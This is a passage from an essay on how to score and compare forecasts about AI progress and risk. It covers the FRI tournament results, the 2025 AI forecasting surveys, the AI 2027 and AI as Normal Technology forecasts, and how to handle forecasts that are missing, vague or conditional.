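Across all resolved questions, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was not statistically significant. It was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the median participant and one who beats 57% of the field. The superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

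Gaps in standard deviations are useful for ranking groups, but they do not convert into odds. Two groups could be nearly level on this scale and still have a fairly large Bayes factor between them if one had made a few confident mistakes, because the log score penalizes those heavily.

Two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, beat the typical participant. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Unlikely events that do not happen barely separate forecasters. If one group gives each of 30 such events a 1% chance and another gives each 3%, the first group wins by only 0.02 nats per question, or 1.8 to 1 over the whole set. An organizer could therefore have dozens of resolved questions and still get most of the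 evidence from three or four surprises.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change algorithm, but no evidence that they beat a straight-line extension of the trend. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to test the camps' theories with near-term scores. If extending a trend forecasts as well as a crowd of specialists, their knowledge of AI or climate policy has added little that these questions could detect.

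The institute then compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of the long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. People who forecast 2024 well were about as likely to be worried about 2100 as people who forecast it badly. An onlooker needs this correlation to decide how far a testing law should shift their estimate of the risk. Taken at face value, a correlation of zero means that a camp's near-term score should hardly shift the estimate.

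### How much a correlation near zero can show

With 169 people, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.15 in either direction. So a strong link between accuracy and worry would probably have been visible, but a modest one might not have been, especially because a score on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill. If luck accounts for 70% of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.27 between skill and risk estimates becomes a correlation of only 0.15 between scores and risk estimates.

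The long-run estimates may also be noisy. In a public survey that accompanied the tournament, people gave estimates of extinction risk about six orders of magnitude lower when they had to answer in odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less, since most experts had already considered the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But nobody had tested this, and even a much smaller effect would make it harder to compare someone who says 0.1% with someone who says 1%.

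The participants were also scored on the same 38 outcomes. If AI progress had stalled in 2023, low forecasts for MATH and MMLU would have scored better than high ones, and the correlation between scores and worry about AI might have looked different even though the participants' beliefs were the same. Recruiting another thousand participants wouldn't solve this, because their scores would depend on the same few years of events. The usual significance test accounts for the number of participants, but not for how few independent events there were.

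The most important limitation is that the camps disagreed little on the near-term questions. The institute's original report on the tournament compared the participants most and least concerned about AI and found "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators", as a reader quotes it under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Suppose the camps had been as close on all 38 questions as they later were on the one about bug-free code, where they said 65% and 70%. Even if one camp's probabilities had been exactly right every time, its expected lead would have been only about 1.25 to 1. We should expect a correlation near zero from such questions, whether or not good judgment about AI in general goes with a particular view of the risk.

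Superforecasters' reputation for accuracy is a common argument for trusting their low estimates of AI risk, and the experts' better forecasts on AI benchmarks are an argument for trusting their higher ones. Given the null result, individual scores across the tournament support neither argument.

A nonzero correlation would be harder to interpret. Earlier tournaments had established that some people reliably forecast better than others over months or a year or two, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes extending such methods to long-range questions as an open problem. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had described existential risk as a field with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

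The next batch of questions resolves in 2030 and should separate the groups better. One asks whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this 9% and the superforecasters 1%. A "yes" would favor the experts by 9 to 1, and a "no" would favor the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. The expected evidence for the group that is right is 0.12 nats if that is the experts and 0.06 if it is the superforecasters. It would therefore take about 25 independent questions of this kind in the first case, and about 50 in the second, to expect a lead of 20 to 1.

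### Why the concerned stood out only on long-range questions

In their journal article on the tournament, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the strongest proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the long run, but not about the short run. These proponents also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk. Karger and colleagues think this fits a bias in which people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely "as the risks of embarrassing accuracy feedback receded". They also find it puzzling that, if the participants were careful Bayesians, four months of discussion with payments for good arguments moved neither side much.

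The first finding has an innocent explanation. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it outperforms people at nearly everything has no reason to make unusual forecasts about benchmarks two years ahead. Both explanations predict agreement on short-run questions, so finding it is poor evidence for one over the other.

The second finding is that the participants who best predicted others' views also gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every cause. This is harder to explain away, because people who overestimate how many others share their fears have made a checkable mistake, of the kind that comes from talking mostly to people who agree. But this is evidence about how well people understand one another. It would bear on the danger of AI only if the same habit had also distorted their reasoning about AI, which is plausible but unproven.

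The incentive applies to low forecasts as well as high ones. A skeptic who gives extinction by 2100 a 0.1% chance is as safe from embarrassment as someone who gives it 30%.

### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) provides a more recent test. It is planned to run for three years, according to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Early on, the institute found few differences between the panel's experts and superforecasters who answered the same questions, but where they disagreed, the experts tended to expect more AI progress.

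So far, the higher forecasts have usually been more accurate, though still too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system's score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

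In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared a wider range of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, while experts were closer. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person three hours. AI reached that level in April. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem. OpenAI announced its agents' Navier–Stokes proof, described earlier, in September 2026. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly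 expected no large effects on output or employment by now.

A better record for these experts does not show that the concerned camp is ahead, because most of them think a catastrophe unlikely. The panel's median expert gives an AI-caused catastrophe a 2% chance by 2050, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports a figure of 0.3% for 2030. This suggests that a forecaster can expect fast progress without expecting disaster, so benchmark forecasts are a risky substitute for views about danger.

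The forecasters Todd found most accurate included people who expect rapid and possibly dangerous change. He considers the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development, among the most accurate forecasts because events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described. But it underestimated revenue, putting the largest AI company at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The scenario also has no log score, because it describes a single future without giving a probability for each step.

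### A survey in which most forecasters were worried

A survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, comes closer to a direct comparison. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 421 people submitted forecasts for the end of 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Some also gave an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results.

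| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is an expert's solution) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
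| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The respondents were nearly right about several benchmarks, a much better result than the 2022 tournament's, though they were forecasting only one year ahead. They were overconfident about revenue. They gave median probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65% to increases in three of the danger ratings that OpenAI assigns to its own models, and all three increases happened. The product of these probabilities is 0.117, slightly less than the 0.125 that someone who said 50% each time would have scored.

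Respondents who expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later. The later group's average score was 0.059 and the earlier group's was −0.014, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2, and a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). The groups did make different forecasts, at least on FrontierMath, where people with earlier dates expected higher AI scores, but the outcomes did not favor either group by much.

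While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. People who answered afterward knew more and gave higher forecasts, so the leaderboard may have compared people who had different information. A running score is meant to prevent this problem. The organizers also published rankings that separated early and late entries, which is the better way to compare them.

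Some prominent people who worry about AI did very well. Cotra came third, although she notes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and far too low on revenue. Three AI Futures Project staff members who forecast under their own names report in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that they finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. A random ranking would place all three that high about once in 1,100 tries. They clearly knew more than the average respondent, who was fairly new to the field. But they study AI progress for a living, and a skeptic who did the same might have finished just as high.

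Binksmith and colleagues planned to test whether people who expect AI to go badly had forecast better than people who don't, but Epoch AI's analysis of the results compares respondents by when they expect human-level AI, not by how dangerous they think it will be. A comparison by risk would also have had few skeptics in it. The survey's organizers recruited mainly through their own newsletter and social media, and three-quarters of the respondents gave more than a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction. Some of the remaining quarter may have been as skeptical as the median skeptic in the 2023 study, who gave 0.12%, but people who said 5%, about forty times as much, would also count as "low risk" in such a survey.

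## When a camp issues few forecasts

The evidence for a camp is the product of the probabilities it gave to everything that happened. If the camp skipped a question, one factor is missing and nobody can calculate the product. Anyone who declares a winner anyway has assumed a value for the missing probability, perhaps without noticing. This problem arises in the debate over AI risk, where some well-known writers have published dozens of dated predictions and others almost none.

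### Ten questions, three answers

Suppose camp A answers ten questions and gives the actual outcome 60% every time. Camp B answers three of them, gives each actual outcome 80%, and leaves the other seven blank. A's likelihood for all ten outcomes is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.0060. B's is 0.8³, or 0.512, multiplied by the seven probabilities it didn't give. Depending on those probabilities, the odds could be anywhere from 85 to 1 in B's favor to unlimited against B. The camps would tie if B had given the seven other outcomes about 53% each.

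A's log scores add up to −5.11. B's total depends on how the scorer handles the blanks:

| Rule for B's seven blanks | Probability credited to B for each | B's log total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up whatever each camp submitted | 100% | −0.67 | B by 85 to 1 |
| Compare average scores, scaled up to ten questions | 80% | −2.23 | B by 18 to 1 |
| Give B the forecast of whoever did answer | 60% | −4.25 | B by 2.4 to 1 |
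| Fill the blanks with 50% | 50% | −5.52 | A by 1.5 to 1 |

A scorer who counts only the three shared questions also finds B ahead by 2.4 to 1, because 0.512 / 0.6³ = 2.4.

Raw totals favor B because skipping a question doesn't lower a camp's score. A log score is never above zero, so every answer short of certainty lowers a camp's total, and a camp that submitted no forecasts would finish with zero, the highest possible total.

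A camp can raise its average score by answering only easy questions. If it gives 99% to the right answer each time, it averages −0.01. A better-informed camp might give 99.5% to the right answers on the same questions and still average lower because it also answered some hard ones.

Scoring each unanswered question as a 50% forecast gives camps a reason to answer, because a camp that trusts its own beliefs expects its forecast to score at least as well as 50%. But that reason is weak for hard questions, where the camp's forecast would be close to 50%. A camp that skips a question expects to lose only 0.02 nats if it would have said 60%, compared with 0.49 nats if it would have said 95%.

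The same rule, which scores a blank as 50%, heavily penalizes a camp for skipping easy questions. Suppose the list includes 30 unlikely events, none of which happens. A camp that gave each one 1% would beat a camp that left them blank by about 800 million to 1, although both probably thought the events unlikely. An organizer could therefore put a camp that issues few forecasts far behind by adding trivial questions. If every question has a public forecast, such as a market price, that would be a better filler than 50%.

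### The specialists rule

Giving B the forecast of whoever did answer is an established method in online learning, the study of programs that forecast one item at a time and learn as they go. *Using and combining predictors that specialize* (Freund, Schapire and colleagues, 1997) studies how to combine many forecasters when some of them abstain. It calls such forecasters specialists, which are awake when they make a forecast and asleep when they don't. For example, a program that sorts news articles by topic can treat each word as a specialist that forecasts an article's topic only if the word appears in the article.

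The program gives every specialist a weight, and its own forecast is the weighted average of the awake specialists' forecasts. Once the outcome is known, it updates the awake specialists' weights by Bayes' theorem, using its own forecast as the overall probability. It does not change the sleeping specialists' weights.

In the ten-question example, both camps start with a weight of 50%. On a question that only A answers, the combined forecast is A's own 60%, so A's weight is multiplied by 0.6/0.6, or 1. B's weight doesn't change either, because the program in effect scores a sleeping specialist as if it had copied the combined forecast. On the first shared question, the combined forecast is 70%, and B's weight rises to 57% while A's falls to 43%. After three shared questions, B has 70% of the weight, the same 2.4 to 1.

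The guarantee against luck still holds under this rule because skipping a question leaves the score unchanged, just as a gambler who sits out a round keeps the same money. If A's probabilities are right, B has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever leading by 20 to 1, however it chooses its questions. B must choose them before the outcomes are known, since otherwise it could withdraw the forecasts that turned out wrong.

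Silence can still be a good strategy. Suppose B knows little about American politics and would say 50% on questions where A gives the actual outcome 90%. B would lose 0.59 nats relative to A on each answer. By staying silent, B gets the benefit of A's forecast without seeing it, so sealed submissions no longer prevent copying. B can also stop after three good answers and keep its lead for the rest of the contest.

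With more than two camps, the specialists rule no longer gives the same result as a direct comparison on shared questions. Suppose a camp C also answers all ten questions and gives every outcome 50%. On the questions B skips, A gains weight from C, and B's weight doesn't change. B finishes ahead of A by 1.7 to 1 if the three questions it answers come first, and by 1.5 to 1 if they come last. An organizer who wants to compare A and B without C affecting the result should score the two directly on the questions they share.

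Freund and colleagues designed the rule to produce good combined forecasts, and it is better suited to that than to picking a winner. On the questions any one specialist answered, the combined forecast can fall behind that specialist by at most 0.69 nats when there are two camps. The same limit applies to how far a reweighted camp can fall behind its best member. Freund and colleagues don't compare the combined forecast with the best single specialist over the whole contest, because there may be no specialist who answered every question.

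For a contest between camps, 2.4 to 1 is the most defensible figure, as long as whoever publishes it also reports that B answered three of the ten questions. Requiring both camps to answer every question would be better still. A camp with no opinion on a question can give a probability close to the public forecast.

### A short record mostly tests starting assumptions

If there have been only a few questions, even a camp that answered them all will have a score that depends heavily on what it believed before the contest, because it has had little chance to learn.

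Suppose two camps share the theory from the earlier benchmark example, in which AI systems have a 90% chance of passing each benchmark if AI progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. They differ only in their starting beliefs. One gives fast progress a 50% chance and the other gives it 10%. AI systems then pass five benchmarks in a row.

| Benchmark | Forecast of the camp that starts at 50% | Forecast of the camp that starts at 10% | Bayes factor |
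|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 18% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 82% | 50% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 89.0% | 82% | 1.09 |
| 4 | 89.9% | 89.0% | 1.01 |
| 5 | 90.0% | 89.9% | 1.00 |
| All five | | | 5.0 |

The first camp leads by 5 to 1, almost exactly the ratio of the starting beliefs. Nearly all of that lead comes from the first two questions. By the fourth question, the camps are making nearly the same forecast.

Statisticians call this the start-up problem. Fong and Holmes point out that a tenth of the terms in a model's evidence come from forecasts based, on average, on less than 5% of the data. In their regression example, a very wide prior gave a model with no slope higher evidence than the correct one. Their remedy is to let each model learn from some of the data first and score it only on the rest. The table shows the correct model's lead over the model with no slope, in nats, scaled to the full 100 data points.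 A negative number means the wrong model scores higher.

| Variance of the prior for the slope | No preparatory phase | 10 points to prepare | 50 points to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.25 | 3.41 | 3.66 |
| 1 | 2.56 | 3.03 | 3.55 |
| 10,000 | −1.99 | 2.89 | 3.53 |

Ten data points are enough to correct the mistake, because they bring the estimate close to the true slope even under the widest prior. After that, all three versions of the correct model forecast almost equally well.

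The preparatory phase makes it harder to see that a model is too complicated, because an unnecessary unknown hurts the score mostly in the early forecasts, which this phase leaves out. Fong and Holmes also tried a needlessly complicated model that allowed the line to curve. With a prior variance of 1, the correct model beat it by 1.54 nats when every forecast counted, but by only 0.38 nats after 50 points of preparation.

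Fong and Holmes suggest making the phase 10% or 50% of the data, depending on the situation. For a camp with five forecasts, 10% is half a forecast. An organizer could discard two forecasts, but in the benchmark example that would cut the lead from 5:1 to 1.1:1. The smaller lead is the right answer for someone who only wants to know whom to trust about the sixth benchmark, since the camps now agree. But it would mislead someone who wants to know whose view of AI was better at the start, because only the discarded forecasts revealed the difference.

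A camp that answered one questionnaire and never updated gains nothing from a preparatory phase. It made all five of its forecasts at the start, so discarding two leaves three that are no better informed. Fong and Holmes could average over a million random choices of which points to prepare on, because the order of their data carries no information, but a camp sees events in only one order, and only the early ones can serve as preparation.

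Before the contest, the camps could instead study how questions from other tournaments resolved and adjust their views. All their new forecasts could then be scored, though five would still be very few.

### Two views from 2025

Two widely read publications from April 2025 show how one side of a debate can make more forecasts than the other. The scenario *AI 2027* describes the development of AI through 2027 in detail. Two weeks later, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect its main economic and social effects to take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor don't regard themselves as AI skeptics, and their essay gives no probability of catastrophe that would place them in a camp. But the two publications are probably the best-known descriptions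 of a fast and a slow future.

*AI 2027* makes many predictions that can be checked. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded 15 numerical predictions from the scenario, which they had helped to write. They estimated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario and concluded that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. In a later note, they raised the figure to about 75% as of July 2026.

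The individual results varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete grew at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace. The higher figure uses the trajectory implied by the scenario's model, while the lower one uses a published graph that contained a mistake.

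Outsiders have also graded the scenario. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found it about a month ahead of events in September 2025. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026) counts 53 predictions in it, including many about security and politics. By April 2026 the tracker listed 27 as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and 4 as behind. The other 22 were still emerging or not yet testable. The success rate is 51% if those 22 are counted and 87% if they are left out, so it again depends on how blanks are treated.

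None of these grades is a log score, because the scenario doesn't give a probability for each prediction. Readers shouldn't assume those probabilities were high, since its authors considered the scenario faster than their median expectation. When it came out, three of them had median dates of 2028, 2031 and 2031 for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply.

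The later updates do give probabilities and median dates, and often revise them. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is close to what a camp needs to do under the scoring procedure, although most of the forecasts are about events that have not happened yet.

Narayanan and Kapoor supply much less. "We have not tried to quantify probabilities," they write, though they did try to make predictions that would reveal whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. They make two fairly specific predictions, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Neither has a date. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference contain others, including one that generative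 AI will mediate most knowledge work, again with no date or probability.

*AI is not normal technology*, a response on the forum LessWrong, says both specific predictions have already been falsified. For forecasting, it cites the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that language models had passed the median member of the public and were about a year behind superforecasters. That finding doesn't refute the prediction, which was about trained humans, particularly teams of them. Alexander's report that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans comes much closer to refuting it. For persuasion, the response cites a study in which GPT-4 usually beat humans in debates, but the prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests. Because the predictions have no deadline, events could refute them but never confirm them.

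In these publications, the two sides never gave probabilities for the same question, so a direct comparison on shared questions doesn't change an onlooker's odds.

A recent example shows how badly the other rules would do. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by 1.7 times or more in November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, then inferred a figure of 1.7 from METR's estimates for Anthropic, which would put this measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*. A forecast of 4% costs 3.2 nats. Raw totals would put Narayanan and Kapoor, who gave no forecast, ahead by more than 25 to 1, and filling the blank with 50% would put them ahead by more than 12 to 1. They would get this credit because AI had advanced faster than its most bullish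 forecasters expected, although they had written that the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself. (The comparison is also unfair to the model, because the 1.7 threshold came from the result.)

### Can a sound view be silent about the next few years?

In a guide published in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they issue few forecasts. They argue that AI will change society slowly even if its abilities improve quickly, because people and institutions take time to adapt. On this view, neither the disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 nor a breakthrough tomorrow should make anyone more or less sympathetic to their position. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered "pretty much like the world in 2025". They added that detailed scenarios for later years make sense only to people who share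 the other side's assumptions.

The two camps partly agree about the near future. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the two teams write that AI will be more or less a normal technology until strong AGI exists. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, members of both teams looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Even if everyone had written down probabilities, the numbers might have been too similar to tell the views apart.

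The Navier–Stokes proof has already cast doubt on one joint prediction in the essay, that AI systems will not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029. If the prediction fails, the odds between the two teams will not change, because both made it.

A view can be well founded and still imply little about the near term. Suppose one seismologist gives a city a 60% chance of a major earthquake in the next century, and another gives it 10%. If each thinks the risk is the same every year, ten years without a major earthquake favor the second by only 1.08 to 1. An onlooker would learn far more from the seismologists' data on the fault than from their forecasting records.

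One objection to a camp that issues few forecasts is that a theory detailed enough to support a confident forecast about the distant future should also imply something unusual about the years before it. Seismologists can at least point to successful forecasts for other faults. If a view is compatible with anything that might happen in the next five years, nothing that happens in those years can give us reason to trust it. The objection seems right, but it applies equally to both camps. When two views lead to the same near-term forecasts, neither is more testable, and a critic who demands early predictions from only one of them is being unfair.

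Uncertainty is a weaker reason not to forecast, because someone who is very unsure can give a wide range or a probability near 50% and lose little to a rival who is equally unsure. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's social effects over the next three to five years are "anyone's guess", and they stress that people's choices could lead to very different futures. A probability can allow for those choices too, just as forecasts about a testing law allow for what politicians might decide.

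Their view has changed little since. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by AI that improves itself. Narayanan and Kapoor have said they are more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement happens, so it is a natural subject for a shared question.

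The workshop could not find a near-term disagreement, but one may now exist. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance, depending on the forecaster, that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Suppose they gave such AI a 1% chance of arriving before 2028. If it did arrive by then, the result would favor their rivals by a factor of 35 to 65. If it did not, the result would favor Narayanan and Kapoor by a factor of 1.5 to 2.8. The score itself only requires Narayanan and Kapoor to state a probability, but the two sides would also have to agree in advance on how to recognize such a system.

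## When forecasts cannot be scored

A camp can publish many forecasts and still have few that can be scored. The wording may be too vague, or people may decide what the camp's view implied only after the event. Some forecasts depend on a condition that is never met. And if a forecast of human extinction comes true, nobody will be left to check it. People often count forecasts like these as successes or failures anyway, whereas a missing forecast at least leaves a visible gap in the record.

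### Words instead of numbers

Suppose a camp calls ten events "likely" and all ten happen. If "likely" meant 55%, the camp gave the whole record a probability of 0.55¹⁰, or 0.0025. If it meant 90%, the camp gave the record a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. The second probability is about 138 times the first, so the Bayes factor against any rival is uncertain by the same factor. The table compares the camp with a rival who said 70% every time, both when all ten events happen and when only seven do.

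| What "likely" meant | All ten events happen | Seven of the ten happen |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | Rival by 11 to 1 | Rival by 1.6 to 1 |
| 70% | Tie | Tie |
| 90% | Camp by 12 to 1 | Rival by 4.6 to 1 |
| 90% when right, 55% when wrong | Camp by 12 to 1 | Camp by 20 to 1 |

If seven of the ten events happen, no fixed meaning for the camp's wording beats the rival's 70%, because 70% is the rate that best fits the record. The camp wins by 20 to 1 only if it remembers its successful forecasts as confident and its failed ones as tentative, which it can do without being dishonest.

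The best fix is to collect numerical forecasts, or to publish a list before the contest that gives each word a number. For old forecasts, a scorer can treat the meaning of "likely" as unknown, like the rate in the spread-out model. If every value from 55% to 90% is equally plausible and the camp meant the same thing each time, the average likelihood favors the camp by 2.9 to 1 after ten successes in ten forecasts, and the rival by 1.3 to 1 after seven in ten. The scorer still has to choose the range, and starting it at 70% would give different odds.

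Some statements are treated as forecasts only after the event. In April 2022, users of Metaculus moved their date for an early form of general AI about five years closer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, publicly wondered what the forecast would look like in three more years. A month later the date moved closer by about the same amount, and he claimed his comment as a successful advance prediction. Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, had accused him of implying that he had a great record when he had hardly any forecasts that others could score.

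In the comments, Eli Tyre pointed out that if the date had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. Another commenter, artifex, replied that most Metaculus users would also have expected the date to move five years closer at some point within three years. On a separate Metaculus question about general AI, artifex gave such a move an 80% chance. Someone who had been certain of it would have beaten artifex by only 1.25 to 1. Within months, the date on that question had also moved the other way, from 2036 in July to 2043 in September.

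### A debate judged in hindsight

The commenters also argued about Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky thought that an AI built by a small group might improve so suddenly that it could take over the world. Hanson expected slower progress, spread across many projects. Yudkowsky had since said that later events fit his view better than Hanson's.

Zack Davis counted one prediction against Hanson, who had expected AI to be able to use Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, well before it could use ordinary human writing. Language models have clearly proved Hanson wrong. But Davis warned that asking whose worldview was "less surprised" by events is not the same as checking a forecasting record, because people who can find reasons for their views can find reasons why events fit those views almost as easily.

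Paul Christiano's verdict on the 2008 debate was mixed. He thought Yudkowsky had clearly been closer than Hanson on how fast AI would progress, and on whether general methods would beat specialized ones. Hanson's estimate of about 300 years had relied on asking researchers how far their fields had come. One had reported 5% progress toward human-level analogical reasoning in 20 years, but when Christiano tried ten puzzles of that kind on an OpenAI model, it solved nine. Christiano thought Yudkowsky looked bad on whether a small group could quickly take over the world, because AI had come to be built in billion-dollar projects that depended more on scale than on clever ideas. Overall, he still preferred Yudkowsky's side.

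Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, disputed the point about small groups. He estimated that OpenAI had about 30 employees when it released GPT-2 and 60 when it released GPT-3. Ten months after Habryka gave this estimate, Davis counted 290 names on GPT-4's contributor list. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view, but added that he had also expected very large teams to keep contributing.

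How much the 290 names should count depends on the probabilities each side would have given beforehand. If Habryka had given a 40% chance that a team of under 50 would build the next leading model, and Christiano had given 5%, the list would have favored Christiano by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6 to 1. Without such numbers, each reader has to supply them after seeing the answer, and small biases compound quickly. If a sympathetic judge overstates one side's probability by a fifth on each of 20 claims, that side gains an undeserved 38 to 1. The judge also chooses which claims from a long debate to include.

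Christiano concluded that the discussion was fairly unproductive, and he supported Jotto999's main point that people should predict something about the world if they want later evidence to change anyone's mind. He and Yudkowsky had managed to agree on one bet, about whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave this a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so the gold-medal results of July 2025 favor Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. Christiano had expected the result to be mostly noise, and 2 to 1 is a small update, but both men had accepted its size in advance.

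The dispute then turned to whether it is fair to criticize forecasts that cannot be scored. One critic saw a double standard in Jotto999 refusing to let Yudkowsky claim a good record without scored forecasts, yet promoting an article that criticized Yudkowsky's unscored forecasts. The post's author replied that this objection would put almost every pundit beyond criticism, and that it is reasonable to point out a statement that seems wrong even if it cannot be scored.

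The reply is right about single statements. Hanson's claim about Cyc was false, and that counts against him. But the size of the penalty depends on how sure he was, which nobody knows. It would be 0.92 nats if he was 60% sure and 3.0 nats if he was 95% sure. Yudkowsky's successes can't be scored for the same reason. Anyone who counts failures when judging a record has to count successes in the same way, and without the probabilities they still can't be added into a total score.

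A better solution is for outsiders to turn each side's arguments into probabilities before the events happen. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier work in which researchers identified four schools of thought about China and asked what each would forecast. Outsiders could do the same for a camp that publishes arguments but no numbers. The score would partly reflect how well the outsiders interpreted the arguments, so the camp should have the chance to correct them before the questions resolve.

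### Conditions that never happen

Some of the most important claims about AI depend on a condition. Suppose camp A says that if the United States has no testing law by 2030, there is a 60% chance of a major AI accident by 2032, and camp B says 5%. If the country passes one by then, both forecasts are void and neither camp's running score changes.

Voiding a question when its condition fails is fair to both camps but wastes most of the information. If the condition holds and A is right, the question favors A by 1.14 nats on average, so three questions should be enough to put A ahead by 20 to 1. If each condition has only a 10% chance of holding, the average falls to 0.11 nats, and A would need about 26 questions.

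Void forecasts do not harm a camp that has also given a probability for the condition. In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues recommend breaking a long-range forecast into a "conditional tree". In one of their examples, forecasters consider whether AI will score above 70% on a coding benchmark by 2030, then whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% a year by 2045, and then whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The forecasters give a 45% chance of fast growth if AI passes the benchmark and 10% if it does not. The whole tree needs seven probabilities, but only three will ever be scored, one at each level. By the chain rule, those three are enough to calculate the evidence. The other four concern histories that did not happen, so we ignore them under Dawid's weak prequential principle.

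A camp that gives only a conditional forecast gets no credit for knowing whether the condition would hold. It can also make its boldest claims depend on conditions so unlikely that it runs little risk of being proved wrong.

A warning may also prevent the accident it warns about. If Congress passes a testing law because of A's 60% forecast, the forecast goes unscored just when it does the most good, because it was conditional on there being no such law. An unconditional forecast would be worse for A, because the accident that the law prevented would count as a miss.

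Comparing two conditional forecasts can also mislead anyone who wants to know whether a policy works. In the 2021 paper, Karger and colleagues give the example of a COVID-19 mask mandate. A forecaster who believes that mandates save lives may still expect more deaths with a mandate than without one, because governments impose mandates when the disease is spreading fast.

Suppose a severe wave would kill 400,000 people, a mild one would kill 200,000, and the two are equally likely. A mandate would cut deaths by 10% in either case. The government imposes a mandate in 80% of severe waves and 20% of mild ones. The correct forecast is 324,000 deaths with a mandate and 240,000 without. A camp could likewise believe that a testing law makes AI safer and still forecast a higher risk if the law passes than if it fails.

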